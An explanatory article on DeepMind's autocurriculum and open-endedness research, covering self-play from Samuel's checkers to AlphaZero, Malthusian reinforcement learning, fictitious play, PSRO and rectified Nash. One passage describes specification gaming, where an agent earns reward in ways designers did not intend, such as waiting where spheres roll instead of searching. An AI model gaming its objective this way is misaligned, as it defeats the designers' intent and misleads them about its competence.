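# Autocurricula, league training and open-endedness research at DeepMind

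## Background: self-play, curricula and the idea of open-endedness

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning programs create for one another by adapting to one another. When one player finds a way to win a game, its opponents face a new problem, and their solution becomes a problem for the first player. The word comes from four researchers at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that became Google DeepMind in 2023. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) proposed that competition and cooperation could supply learners with new tasks that nobody has to design. Their proposal drew on self-play, a method dating from the 1950s in which a program improves by playing against itself. DeepMind's later work also drew on the work of open-endedness researchers, who study why biological evolution keeps producing new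 forms and whether a computer could do the same.

### Agents, rewards and tasks that run out

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that observes an environment and chooses actions, by trial and error. Some actions lead to a numerical reward, and training makes those actions more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In recent systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

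Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, give an example from XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D world. A player receives reward whenever it is near a purple sphere. It can stand still if the sphere starts beside it, but if the sphere starts out of sight, it has to search and may need to remember which paths it has already tried. An untrained policy moves at random and occasionally reaches the sphere by luck. When it does, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the moves before the reward slightly more probable in the next attempt.

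An attempt in XLand lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes. The reward rₜ is 1 at each step t when the player meets its goal and 0 otherwise. The player is trained to maximise the expected total, V = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where a discount γ below 1 makes early reward count for more than late reward.

Once the player walks straight to the sphere from any starting point, V is as high as it can go, and the player learns nothing from further training on the same task. A task can also be too hard to learn from. If a random policy never reaches the sphere, it gets no reward, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

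The usual remedy is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks in an order that helps learning. A designer might put the sphere beside the player at first, then across the room, then behind a wall, then on an upper floor. Agents can learn behaviour this way that they would not otherwise acquire. But someone has to design every stage, and the agent's progress ends with the last one. Generating tasks by computer reduces some of that work, but the designer still needs a way to choose which tasks to use when. Stooke and colleagues had a vast supply of generated games, but found that reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of them did not succeed.

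### When the task is another player

A second player can take the place of the sphere. In XLand's version of hide and seek, the seeker scores at each step when it sees the hider, and the hider scores at every other step. Subtracting a half from each player's reward at each step makes the two rewards add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses.

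The seeker's best policy now depends on the hider. In game theory, a best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. If the hider always crouches behind the same wall, the seeker's best response is to look there. Once the seeker does that, the hider's best response is to hide somewhere else. The seeker's old policy then stops working, so the seeker has a new task without any designer changing the game.

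This process can reach a stable point. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, paper scores ½ − ¼ = ¼ of a point per round on average, rock scores 0 and scissors scores −¼, so paper is the best response. Against an opponent who plays all three equally often, every move scores 0 on average. If both players mix their moves in this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

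When two learners reach a Nash equilibrium, they are in the same position as a single learner that has solved its task. Each already plays a best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough for a person to work out the equilibrium on paper. Go and chess have finite but enormous sets of strategies, and Leibo and colleagues observed that self-play seems able to keep producing new ideas in those games.

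### Self-play from checkers to chess

Arthur Samuel of IBM built the first well-known program to learn in this way. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than its programmer after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, so the opponent grew stronger along with the learner. If Alpha failed repeatedly, usually three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, a crude way to get it out of a dead end.

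Samuel's method worked, though erratically at first, and it relied heavily on his input. The program selected features from a list of 38 that he had written, and he found no satisfactory way for it to generate its own.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a neural network that played both sides of a backgammon game, choosing moves by estimating the likely outcome of each position. After each move the training algorithm shifted the network's earlier estimates towards the latest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network began with random weights and played so badly that games ran to hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, with no information except the positions of the pieces, it matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features.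 A later version with those features added lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, and top players changed their opening moves because of TD-Gammon.

Tesauro doubted that the method would transfer easily. Dice push a backgammon program into varied positions, but he warned that in a game without chance, a program that plays only itself might see a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. He expected that such games would need an artificial source of randomness.

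Two decades later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional Go players, 4–1. Plaat recounts in *Learning to Play* (2026) that specialists had thought such play was at least ten years away. AlphaGo had started from thousands of human games. Silver and Hassabis, in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), announced a successor that used none. It began with random play and, after three days of games against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee.

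Two months later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. The core of it is a loop between a network and a search:

- For any position, the network puts out move probabilities **p** and a prediction v of the final result.
- A tree search plays out many continuations, guided by **p** and v, and returns better move probabilities **π**. AlphaZero picks its moves for both sides from **π**.
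- When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss pulls the prediction towards the true result. The second pulls the network's move choices towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to copy. AlphaZero also adds noise to the move probabilities so that it keeps exploring, which is roughly the remedy Tesauro had in mind. It overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it.

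Training no longer relied on human players or hand-made features. It still needed the rules, the design of the algorithm and a great deal of hardware, including 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the self-play games. The result was also narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess player's training did not prepare it for shogi or for a different kind of task, such as finding a purple sphere.

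People also still decided what counted as winning, and harder opponents do not correct a mistake in that choice. Samuel noted that reversing one sign in his program's scoring, so that losing pieces counted as good, would make it play "give-away" checkers, and that learning would then only make it better at giving pieces away. Specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, is harder to spot than a wrong sign. For example, a designer who wants an agent to learn to search for spheres might reward it for being near one, and the agent might instead learn to wait at the foot of a slope where spheres tend to roll. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists specification gaming among the risks of systems that keep generating their own challenges.

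### Open-endedness and the trouble with objectives

The term "open-endedness" became prominent in artificial life, a field where researchers build simulated organisms that reproduce, mutate and compete. According to Hughes and colleagues, it emerged from attempts to measure and replicate the growing complexity and perpetual novelty of biological evolution. Evolution has no final task and has kept producing new forms for four billion years. Researchers in the field still disagree about how to measure open-endedness. One method counts how many generations an organism has persisted.

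In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that an evolving system must meet to be open-ended. Individuals must satisfy some minimal criterion before they can reproduce. New kinds of individuals must create new ways of satisfying that criterion. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the system's representation of them must not limit their complexity. The second condition closely resembles an autocurriculum. For example, grazing animals can live only where there are plants, and their presence allows predators to live by hunting them.

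Stanley and Joel Lehman drew a more provocative lesson from evolution, that pursuing a goal directly can prevent a search from reaching it. A typical search algorithm makes small changes to a candidate solution and keeps those that bring it closer to the objective, which works only if the intermediate steps look like progress. If a robot in a maze is scored by its distance from the exit, a dead end beside the exit scores well, while the true route scores badly because it first leads away. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less its score helps to guide the search. Similarly, vacuum tubes were used in radios long before anyone built a computer out of them, and an inventor in the early 1900s who judged every device by its resemblance to a computer would have discarded them.

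Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, drops the objective and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they found that it did significantly better than a search that pursued the objective directly, both on maze navigation and on two-legged walking in simulation.

A robot in a maze has only so many places to end up, so a search for new behaviour will reach the exit sooner or later. In a larger space most novelty is worthless, and Hughes and colleagues say the field's main difficulty is designing a search that regularly produces things that are both new and interesting to people. They also cite a more demanding test, a 2019 system called POET, which trained a population of agents, each on its own slowly changing terrain, and occasionally moved agents from one terrain to another. Some ended up crossing terrain that agents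 trained on it directly could not. POET's agents did pursue rewards, however, so the result is stronger evidence for indirect routes than for giving up objectives.

*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) brought the subject to a wider audience in December 2017, the month of the AlphaZero paper. It presented open-endedness as a grand challenge of computer science alongside AI, and suggested that it might be a way of discovering intelligence. By then, self-play and novelty search had quite different ways of dealing with an exhausted task. Self-play keeps the objective of winning and lets the opponent change, while novelty search can keep going because it has no objective to reach.

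### The DeepMind work in outline

The main works appeared in this order:

- **July 2018:** DeepMind researchers report agents that learn a team game, Capture the Flag, by playing in a population.
- **January 2019:** DeepMind announces AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II from human games and then in a "league" of competing agents.
- **March 2019:** Leibo and colleagues publish the autocurriculum manifesto.
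- **July 2021:** Stooke and colleagues present XLand and an agent that trained on a huge range of its games.
- **January 2023:** DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team introduces AdA, an agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks within minutes, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).
- **2024:** DeepMind presents Genie, a model that generates playable worlds, and Hughes and colleagues publish a formal definition of open-endedness based on novelty and learnability.

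The AlphaStar team won its test matches in December 2018 and described its league in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) two months before the manifesto came out, so these works are not simply applications of the manifesto's theory. People and shared ideas are the main connection between them. Edward Hughes worked on the manifesto, AdA and the 2024 paper. Max Jaderberg and Wojciech Czarnecki worked on Capture the Flag, AlphaStar and XLand. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the manifesto, also worked on Capture the Flag. Graepel and Marc Lanctot, the manifesto's remaining author, had also worked on AlphaZero. Only AdA built directly on one of the other works, by training in an extended version of XLand.

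## The 2019 manifesto: how interacting learners create challenges for one another

Leibo and colleagues open their manifesto with a one-player version of Go, in which the player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. The grid is the same, so all the extra difficulty comes from the opponent.

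Leibo and colleagues defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments, so an agent learning alone that has mastered its environment can only become more intelligent if someone supplies another. They thought much of AI research depended on people supplying environments in this way. Researchers had built 3D simulations in which agents learned to navigate mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests from psychology, but each new environment took work comparable to designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues called this bottleneck the "problem problem".

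They argued that living things face no such shortage, because species create environments for one another. For example, early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it.

### How a rival's change of strategy becomes a task

In the manifesto's argument, a player has to learn both a strategic choice, such as whether to cooperate or where to hide, and an implementation policy, the sequence of elementary actions that carries out the choice. The implementation policy is trivial in rock-paper-scissors, but in a 3D game of hide and seek, a hider that would be safest upstairs still has to learn how to get there.

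If the seeker wanders at random and finds the hider equally often on both floors, the hider gains nothing by learning to climb. When the seeker starts to search the ground floor thoroughly, hiding upstairs becomes more valuable, and training begins to reinforce the movements that lead there. The seeker's new strategy has given the hider a new movement problem. Once the hider can climb reliably, the seeker has to learn to follow it.

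Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in the value of a policy relative to other policies. A challenge can also be an opportunity. For example, an animal that drifts to an uninhabited island may be able to feed in ways that competitors made impossible on the mainland.

This is also the manifesto's answer to the problem that training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs. Agents usually have to explore by sometimes taking actions that look worse than the best one they know, which reduces their reward. An agent surrounded by other learners can avoid this trade-off by always doing what currently looks best, because the others keep changing what that is and so lead it into new situations. The manifesto calls this "exploration by exploitation". It only helps if the other learners lead the agent into useful situations, and the authors' best experimental evidence for that came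 from a game with crowds.

### Challenges from rivals: Malthusian reinforcement learning

In the manifesto, an exogenous challenge is one that comes from competition with a rival outside the learner. Self-play in chess produces such challenges, but only between two players. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), co-written by three of the manifesto's four authors, extends them to larger groups. It draws on Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that rising incomes make populations grow. In the paper's algorithm, a group that does well in some place becomes larger there, and the crowding then makes its old behavior less rewarding.

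The algorithm has "species" and "islands". All members of a species share one neural network, and each island is a separate copy of the game. A species has a weight wᵢ for each island i, and the probability of sending a member there is μᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ). After each episode, the algorithm computes the average reward φᵢ of the species' members on each island and changes the weights by

Δwᵢ = α μᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), where fᵢ = φᵢ − η log μᵢ

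and f̄ is the average of f over the islands, weighted by μ. The rate α controls how fast populations move, and the term with η keeps a few members on poor islands. For example, suppose a species of 960 has two equally populated islands, with average rewards of 10 and 6. With α = 0.1, the weights change by +0.1 and −0.1, and the expected population of the better island rises from 480 to about 528. The total stays at 960, to limit the computing cost, so this is really a model of migration.

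The first test was a game called Clamity. Each agent starts as a swimming larva in the middle of a map and can settle at any time, after which it grows a shell, filters food and can never move again. An episode lasts 250 steps, so an agent that settles at step t earns roughly (250 − t) times its feeding rate. Settling one step earlier always earns slightly more reward, so ordinary training leads agents to settle at once. Much richer nutrient patches lie more than ten steps away, but an agent has to swim past many acceptable places to find them.

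Agents that trained alone never escaped this trap. A second set, which received an extra curiosity reward for reaching situations they predicted badly, found the patches only occasionally. In the Malthusian version, clams whose shells touched got no food, so crowded agents did better by spreading out, and some reached the patches. The researchers then tested members of the species alone on an island, and the agents still consistently swam to the patches.

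Much of this effect came from crowding rather than from changing populations. Agents that trained in a fixed group of 32 also found the patches, though apparently less reliably, and they eventually went back to settling immediately. The researchers chose 32 because most of the Malthusian runs converged to about that number on their best islands. Population growth therefore did not keep supplying new challenges indefinitely. Clamity also suits the method unusually well, because agents reach the food by swimming away from the crowd.

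A second game, Allelopathy, tested whether population changes help agents divide up work. Two types of shrub suppress each other's growth, and an agent gets more reward the longer it keeps eating one type. Agents that specialize in one shrub therefore help those that specialize in the other, because removing one type lets the other grow. Four species of 240 members each got more reward, both in total and per agent, than one species of 960. A single species has to store both specialisms in one network and learn when to use each, whereas separate species can drift into different roles.

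### Challenges inside a group: the commons and its guards

Cooperation also produces challenges. Leibo and colleagues call a challenge endogenous if it comes from conflict or poor coordination among the parts of a larger unit, such as the cells of a body or the members of a society. In cancer, for example, cells multiply in ways that harm the body. Their main example is a shared resource such as a pasture, where each person's interest conflicts with the group's.

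Suppose ten herders share a pasture for a season. An extra animal earns its owner 5 but eats grass worth 10, and the ten herders share that loss equally. The owner gains 5 − 1 = 4, whatever the others do. But if all ten add an animal, each earns 5 and loses 10, so everyone ends up 5 worse off. One herder cannot save the pasture by holding back, so a solution has to change the behaviour of many herders at once. The manifesto's term for such a solution is an institution, a system of rules, norms or beliefs. If the herders agree on a fine of 6 for each extra animal, adding one brings its owner 4 − 6 = −2, so nobody does it.

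But someone has to enforce the fine. Suppose each herder patrols for a tenth of the season at a cost of 2, and everyone overgrazes whenever no one is on patrol. A herder who skips a turn saves 2 and loses only a tenth of 5, or ½. If all ten skip, each saves 2 and loses 5. The herders now have the same problem with patrolling that they had with grazing. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The herders could also fine anyone who misses a patrol. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) traces this idea of punishing people who fail to punish to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who called such rules metanorms. A fine of 2 would be enough here, but someone would have to keep track of who patrolled.

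Leibo and colleagues propose that solving a social dilemma in one place always makes another appear elsewhere. A society could then face an unending series of problems even without an outside rival. Other researchers had published models in which the series stops, and Leibo and colleagues respond mostly by pointing to difficulties these models leave out. Some assume that offenders are easy to spot, which is true of farmland but not of many other shared resources. Others assume that many people can punish together but ignore the effort of organising them. A third kind relies on reputation, which people can fake.

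These replies show that enforcement nearly always takes some effort, but they don't show that the series never ends. Checking a list of patrols may take far less effort than patrolling, and at some level the remaining temptation could be too small to matter. The manifesto lists a formal statement of the principle, and experiments that could refute it, among its open questions.

Their evidence from learning agents was also slight. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), some agents learned to punish others that took too much from a common resource. But the researchers had given the agents a dislike of unequal rewards, so the motive to punish did not emerge by itself.

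### The authors' doubts, and two ways to keep what is learned

Leibo and colleagues thought such challenges might not be varied enough to solve the problem problem. Learners can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, relearning old answers to the same challenges. Forgetting makes this more likely, because a strategy that has disappeared can succeed again once the learners no longer remember how to beat it. Another difficulty is that other animals also compete and cooperate, yet only humans have built up technology over thousands of years. They attributed this to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, and suggested two feedback loops that could have put it to use.

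In the cumulative-culture loop, competition for limited resources in a growing population leads people to invent things. Others copy the useful inventions, which allows the population to grow further. A larger population also loses fewer skills, because a skill no longer disappears when a single master craftsman dies.

The self-domestication loop starts with cooperation. A larger group gives people more chances to break its norms, for instance through violence. Small societies have often executed violent members, and over many generations this could have made humans less aggressive. People who are more tolerant of strangers have more opportunity to develop language. Language helps them share information about reputations and agree on whom to punish, so the group can maintain more elaborate institutions.

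Both loops are hypotheses about human history. The manifesto supports parts of them with archaeology and earlier models, but leaves open how to reproduce either loop in a computer.

### Do arms races in nature go on for ever?

Biologists can watch arms races directly by growing bacteria together with phages, the viruses that infect them. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reviews decades of such experiments. In early studies of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the race ended after 0.5 to 1.5 cycles. In one cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then overcome it. Many different mutations can alter or remove the molecule that a phage attaches to, but the phage needs a specific change to attach again.

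Another pair, the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2, kept coevolving for much longer. For 200 to 250 bacterial generations, the bacteria evolved resistance to more and more phages, and the phages evolved to infect more and more bacteria. This escalation then slowed because broad resistance and broad infectivity both reduce fitness in other ways. After that, the populations oscillated. Phages adapted to whichever bacteria were common, which gave rare types an advantage until they became common themselves.

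This is close to the cycling that worried Leibo and colleagues, and it happened in living organisms without a designer. The outcome depends on conditions, however. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) found that mixing bacteria and viruses in soil shifted them from oscillation to an arms race. These experiments also leave out much of what the manifesto takes from evolution. A culture with two species offers little scope for anything like the arrival of oxygen, which opened up new ways of living rather than escalating an old conflict.

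### What later work did with the open questions

By 2024 Leibo and other DeepMind researchers had become more explicit about the limits of competition. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) wrote that arms races alone produce limited innovation and that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", in which each discovery makes further ones possible. They did not expect cooperation to be a simple solution either, because when cells or insects form a tightly integrated group, the members tend to become simpler, and the group may then innovate less.

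The word "autocurriculum" spread beyond DeepMind. OpenAI's hide-and-seek paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), used the term in its title six months after the manifesto. Researchers now also apply it to systems without social interaction, in which a program generates environments for a single agent.

One follow-up, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), used interacting agents to make tests instead of training tasks. It combined hand-built games with groups of previously trained agents. The agents being tested could practise the game but met these partners only in the test. Changing the partners made a new test without a new game, and the team produced more than 80 tests this way. That eased the "problem problem" for evaluation, but a later contest showed that variety alone does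 not guarantee a good test. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed entries from 23 teams on 51 unseen scenarios. The winner had used hard-coded rules for particular games, and the top entries tended to score best where cooperation was unnecessary.

Cook, Lu and colleagues, including Hughes and Leibo, studied cumulative culture in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). Each new generation of agents could watch the best agent of the previous one, though less often as training went on, and was rewarded only for its own performance. In a task that required memorising a sequence of digits, agents with one earlier generation to learn from outperformed an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. In one version of the experiment, however, agents that had trained beside a nearly perfect demonstrator later improved less, apparently because they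 relied on it too much. These results are the clearest sign that part of the loop can work in a computer, but the tasks were small, the researchers' program picked the best agent of each generation, and on a route-planning task the gains shrank after two generations.

Work on the cooperative half of the manifesto first continued with reinforcement learning. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents saw every punishment in their group and learned which behaviour the group disapproved of. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they benefited everyone. However, the researchers had built in a motive to punish in accord with the group, which largely determined in advance who would enforce the rules.

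Hughes later tried language models, which need no such addition because they were trained on a great deal of text about human norms. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets double that amount. Partners never met twice, but donors could see how a recipient had recently treated others. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

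Over ten generations, cooperation rose only among agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two of their five runs failed. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o became less generous. When the researchers allowed agents to pay to punish others, the Claude agents almost never did so and became richer on average, while agents based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer. All three models are now old and each had only five runs, but the results suggest that the power to punish does not by itself produce a working institution.

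*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further in taking culture as given. It models people as something like language models that act by working out what a person like them would do in a situation like this. Rewards are no longer a basic part of the theory, and individuals start with a culture instead of having to create one. Leibo and colleagues accept that this tells them less about how culture first arose, which was the question behind the manifesto's two loops.

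## Why self-play can go in circles, and the algorithms that prevent it

Leibo and colleagues worried that interacting learners might keep relearning old answers to the same challenges. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock, and each new version is a best response to the one before. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, so the learner seems to improve at each step, yet the fourth version is identical to the first. Game theorists call such a game non-transitive because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

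Exploitability, the average score that a best response gets against a policy, is a better measure of progress. Every version in this cycle has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because an opponent who knows which move is coming wins every round. Playing the three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

### Answering the average of the past

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, differs from self-play only in the opponent. Each new version is a best response to the average of all earlier versions, which is the same as facing an opponent that picks one of them at random every round. If the learner has played rock r times, paper p times and scissors s times, rock would have scored s − p in total against those moves, paper r − s and scissors p − r.

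After one round of rock, paper has the highest total. It stays the best answer for three rounds, if the learner keeps its current move whenever two moves tie. The record is then one rock and three papers, so scissors takes over and lasts for six rounds. Rock follows for nine rounds, paper for twelve, scissors for fifteen and rock for eighteen. The learner is still going round the same circle, but more and more slowly, and its record evens out:

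| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 64 | 44% | 23% | 33% | 0.11 |
| 9,964 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.008 |

Only the learner's average play approaches the equilibrium. Even after 9,964 rounds, its latest version always plays the same move and would lose to any opponent who knew that move.

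Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but convergence can be very slow. In the table, halving the exploitability takes about four times as many rounds, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in general. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game with 10 moves in which halving takes about eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that this factor can be arbitrarily large. It is about 256 in their game with 76 moves.

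When the players are neural networks, fictitious play also wastes a lot of training on old, weak opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the AlphaStar team's remedy, prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses past opponents according to how often the learner beats them.

### Policy Space Response Oracles

Another approach is to weight past versions by how useful they are as opponents. Double oracle, an algorithm from 2003, does this by computing a Nash equilibrium among the strategies found so far. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to games too large for exact calculation. They called their algorithm Policy Space Response Oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response, and PSRO uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate one.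 It keeps a population of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies against one another and record their average scores in a table.
2. Use the table to compute a mixture of the policies.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

Several older methods differ only in step 2. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives self-play, which can cycle endlessly through rock, paper and scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table give double oracle.

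With Nash weights, PSRO solves rock-paper-scissors in two rounds of training. If the population starts with only rock, the mixture is all rock, and the first round finds paper. With only rock and paper available, paper never loses, so the equilibrium is all paper and the second round finds scissors. The population now contains all three moves, and its equilibrium is the equal mixture. Every move scores 0 against that mixture, so no new policy can score higher and the algorithm stops. A learner trained against scissors alone would have gone back to rock.

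The curriculum also stops at this point, because the population now contains all three pure strategies in rock-paper-scissors. It must eventually stop in any finite game, since each round of double oracle adds at least one new strategy until the algorithm reaches an equilibrium. So PSRO can prevent cycling, but it cannot supply new challenges forever.

The double oracle algorithm can take an enormous number of rounds to finish, though. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players each pick a whole number below some limit. The higher number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The best choice is the largest number allowed, but if the highest number in the population is 5, the best response is 6, then 7, and so on. With numbers of up to 20 binary digits, an algorithm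 that starts from zero needs about a million rounds. This autocurriculum is long, but at every stage the learner only has to add one. Zhang and Sandholm say that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in very large games.

### Separating skill from cycles

Most games involve both skill and cycles. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues at DeepMind proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Let φ(v, w) be the average score of agent v against agent w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and the score is the difference in ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). It is cyclic if every agent averages zero against the whole population, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. An agent's rating in the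 transitive part is its average score against the population.

For example, suppose three agents get these scores:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

A beats B by 4 points, and B beats C by 4. In both cases the winner's rating is 1 point higher, so skill explains 1 point of the margin and the remainder is 3. C beats A by 1 point, but its rating is 2 points lower, so on skill alone it would lose by 2. The remainder is again 3 points. The cyclic part of the game is therefore rock-paper-scissors with 3 points for a win.

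If self-play starts with C, it moves to B, then A, then back to C, so the learner's rating rises from −1 to 0 to 1 and then drops back to −1. If the cyclic part were worth only 1 point, A would beat both others and self-play would stop at A. Self-play therefore works when differences in skill outweigh the cycles, which is roughly what happens in chess and Go.

The ratings depend on who is in the population. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 1 and lowers A's to ½, although no agent has changed. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same split to the preferences used in aligning language models, proves that the split is unique for a uniformly weighted population, but the ratings still depend on which agents are counted. Balduzzi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole populations. Each population plays its best mixture of agents against the other's,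 so duplicates make no difference.

### Rectified Nash: training agents on the opponents they beat

Balduzzi and colleagues also thought that reaching an equilibrium was too modest a goal. In their example, the disc game, each agent is a point in a circle of radius 1. The score between two agents is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle between them. Three agents evenly spaced around the centre play rock-paper-scissors, and their equal mixture behaves like an agent at the centre, which ties with everyone, so PSRO with Nash weights stops there. But three agents halfway to the edge beat one another by only about 0.22, while three at the edge would win by 0.87. A population at the edge would be much better at punishing an opponent who always played the same way.

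An alternative, the rectified Nash response, trains each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against agents that it beats or ties with. Rock trains against scissors and learns to beat it by more, as paper does against rock and scissors does against paper. In the disc game, this pushes all three outwards. Training agents against opponents that beat them has the opposite effect, though it may seem more natural. Rock would train against paper and become more like scissors, paper would become more like rock, and all three would move towards the centre and lose their distinctive strengths.

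The researchers tested this on two games with strong cycles. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. For the same amount of training, rectified Nash produced stronger populations than ordinary Nash weights, equal weights or self-play, and self-play usually did worst. But when the researchers kept every agent from self-play instead of just the last, self-play did slightly better in Blotto than ordinary Nash weights or equal weights. Much of the benefit in Blotto may therefore have come from keeping old agents.

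*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) found a serious flaw in the rectified method. It added a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others by 2/5 of a point. The rectified method finds rock, paper and scissors as before, then trains rock against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock scores ½ against that mixture and the fourth move would score only 2/5, so training returns rock again. The same happens with paper and scissors, and the algorithm stops without finding the fourth move, which is the best in the game. Ordinary PSRO finds it because it trains against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, where the fourth move scores 2/5 and the others score 0.

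The problem also occurs in poker. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) reports that rectified Nash stopped too early in two small poker games and did not make the population more diverse, although Balduzzi and colleagues designed it for a class of symmetric games that does not include poker. Training on strengths can make existing styles more extreme, but an algorithm also needs a way to find a style that beats them all.

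### Do real games look like spinning tops?

No population of practical size could cover endless cycles at every level of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argued that cycling is more limited in the games people enjoy. It compares such a game to a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, and narrow at the upper end because strong players leave fewer weaknesses for a special style to exploit. It is widest in the middle, where many styles beat some rivals and lose to others.

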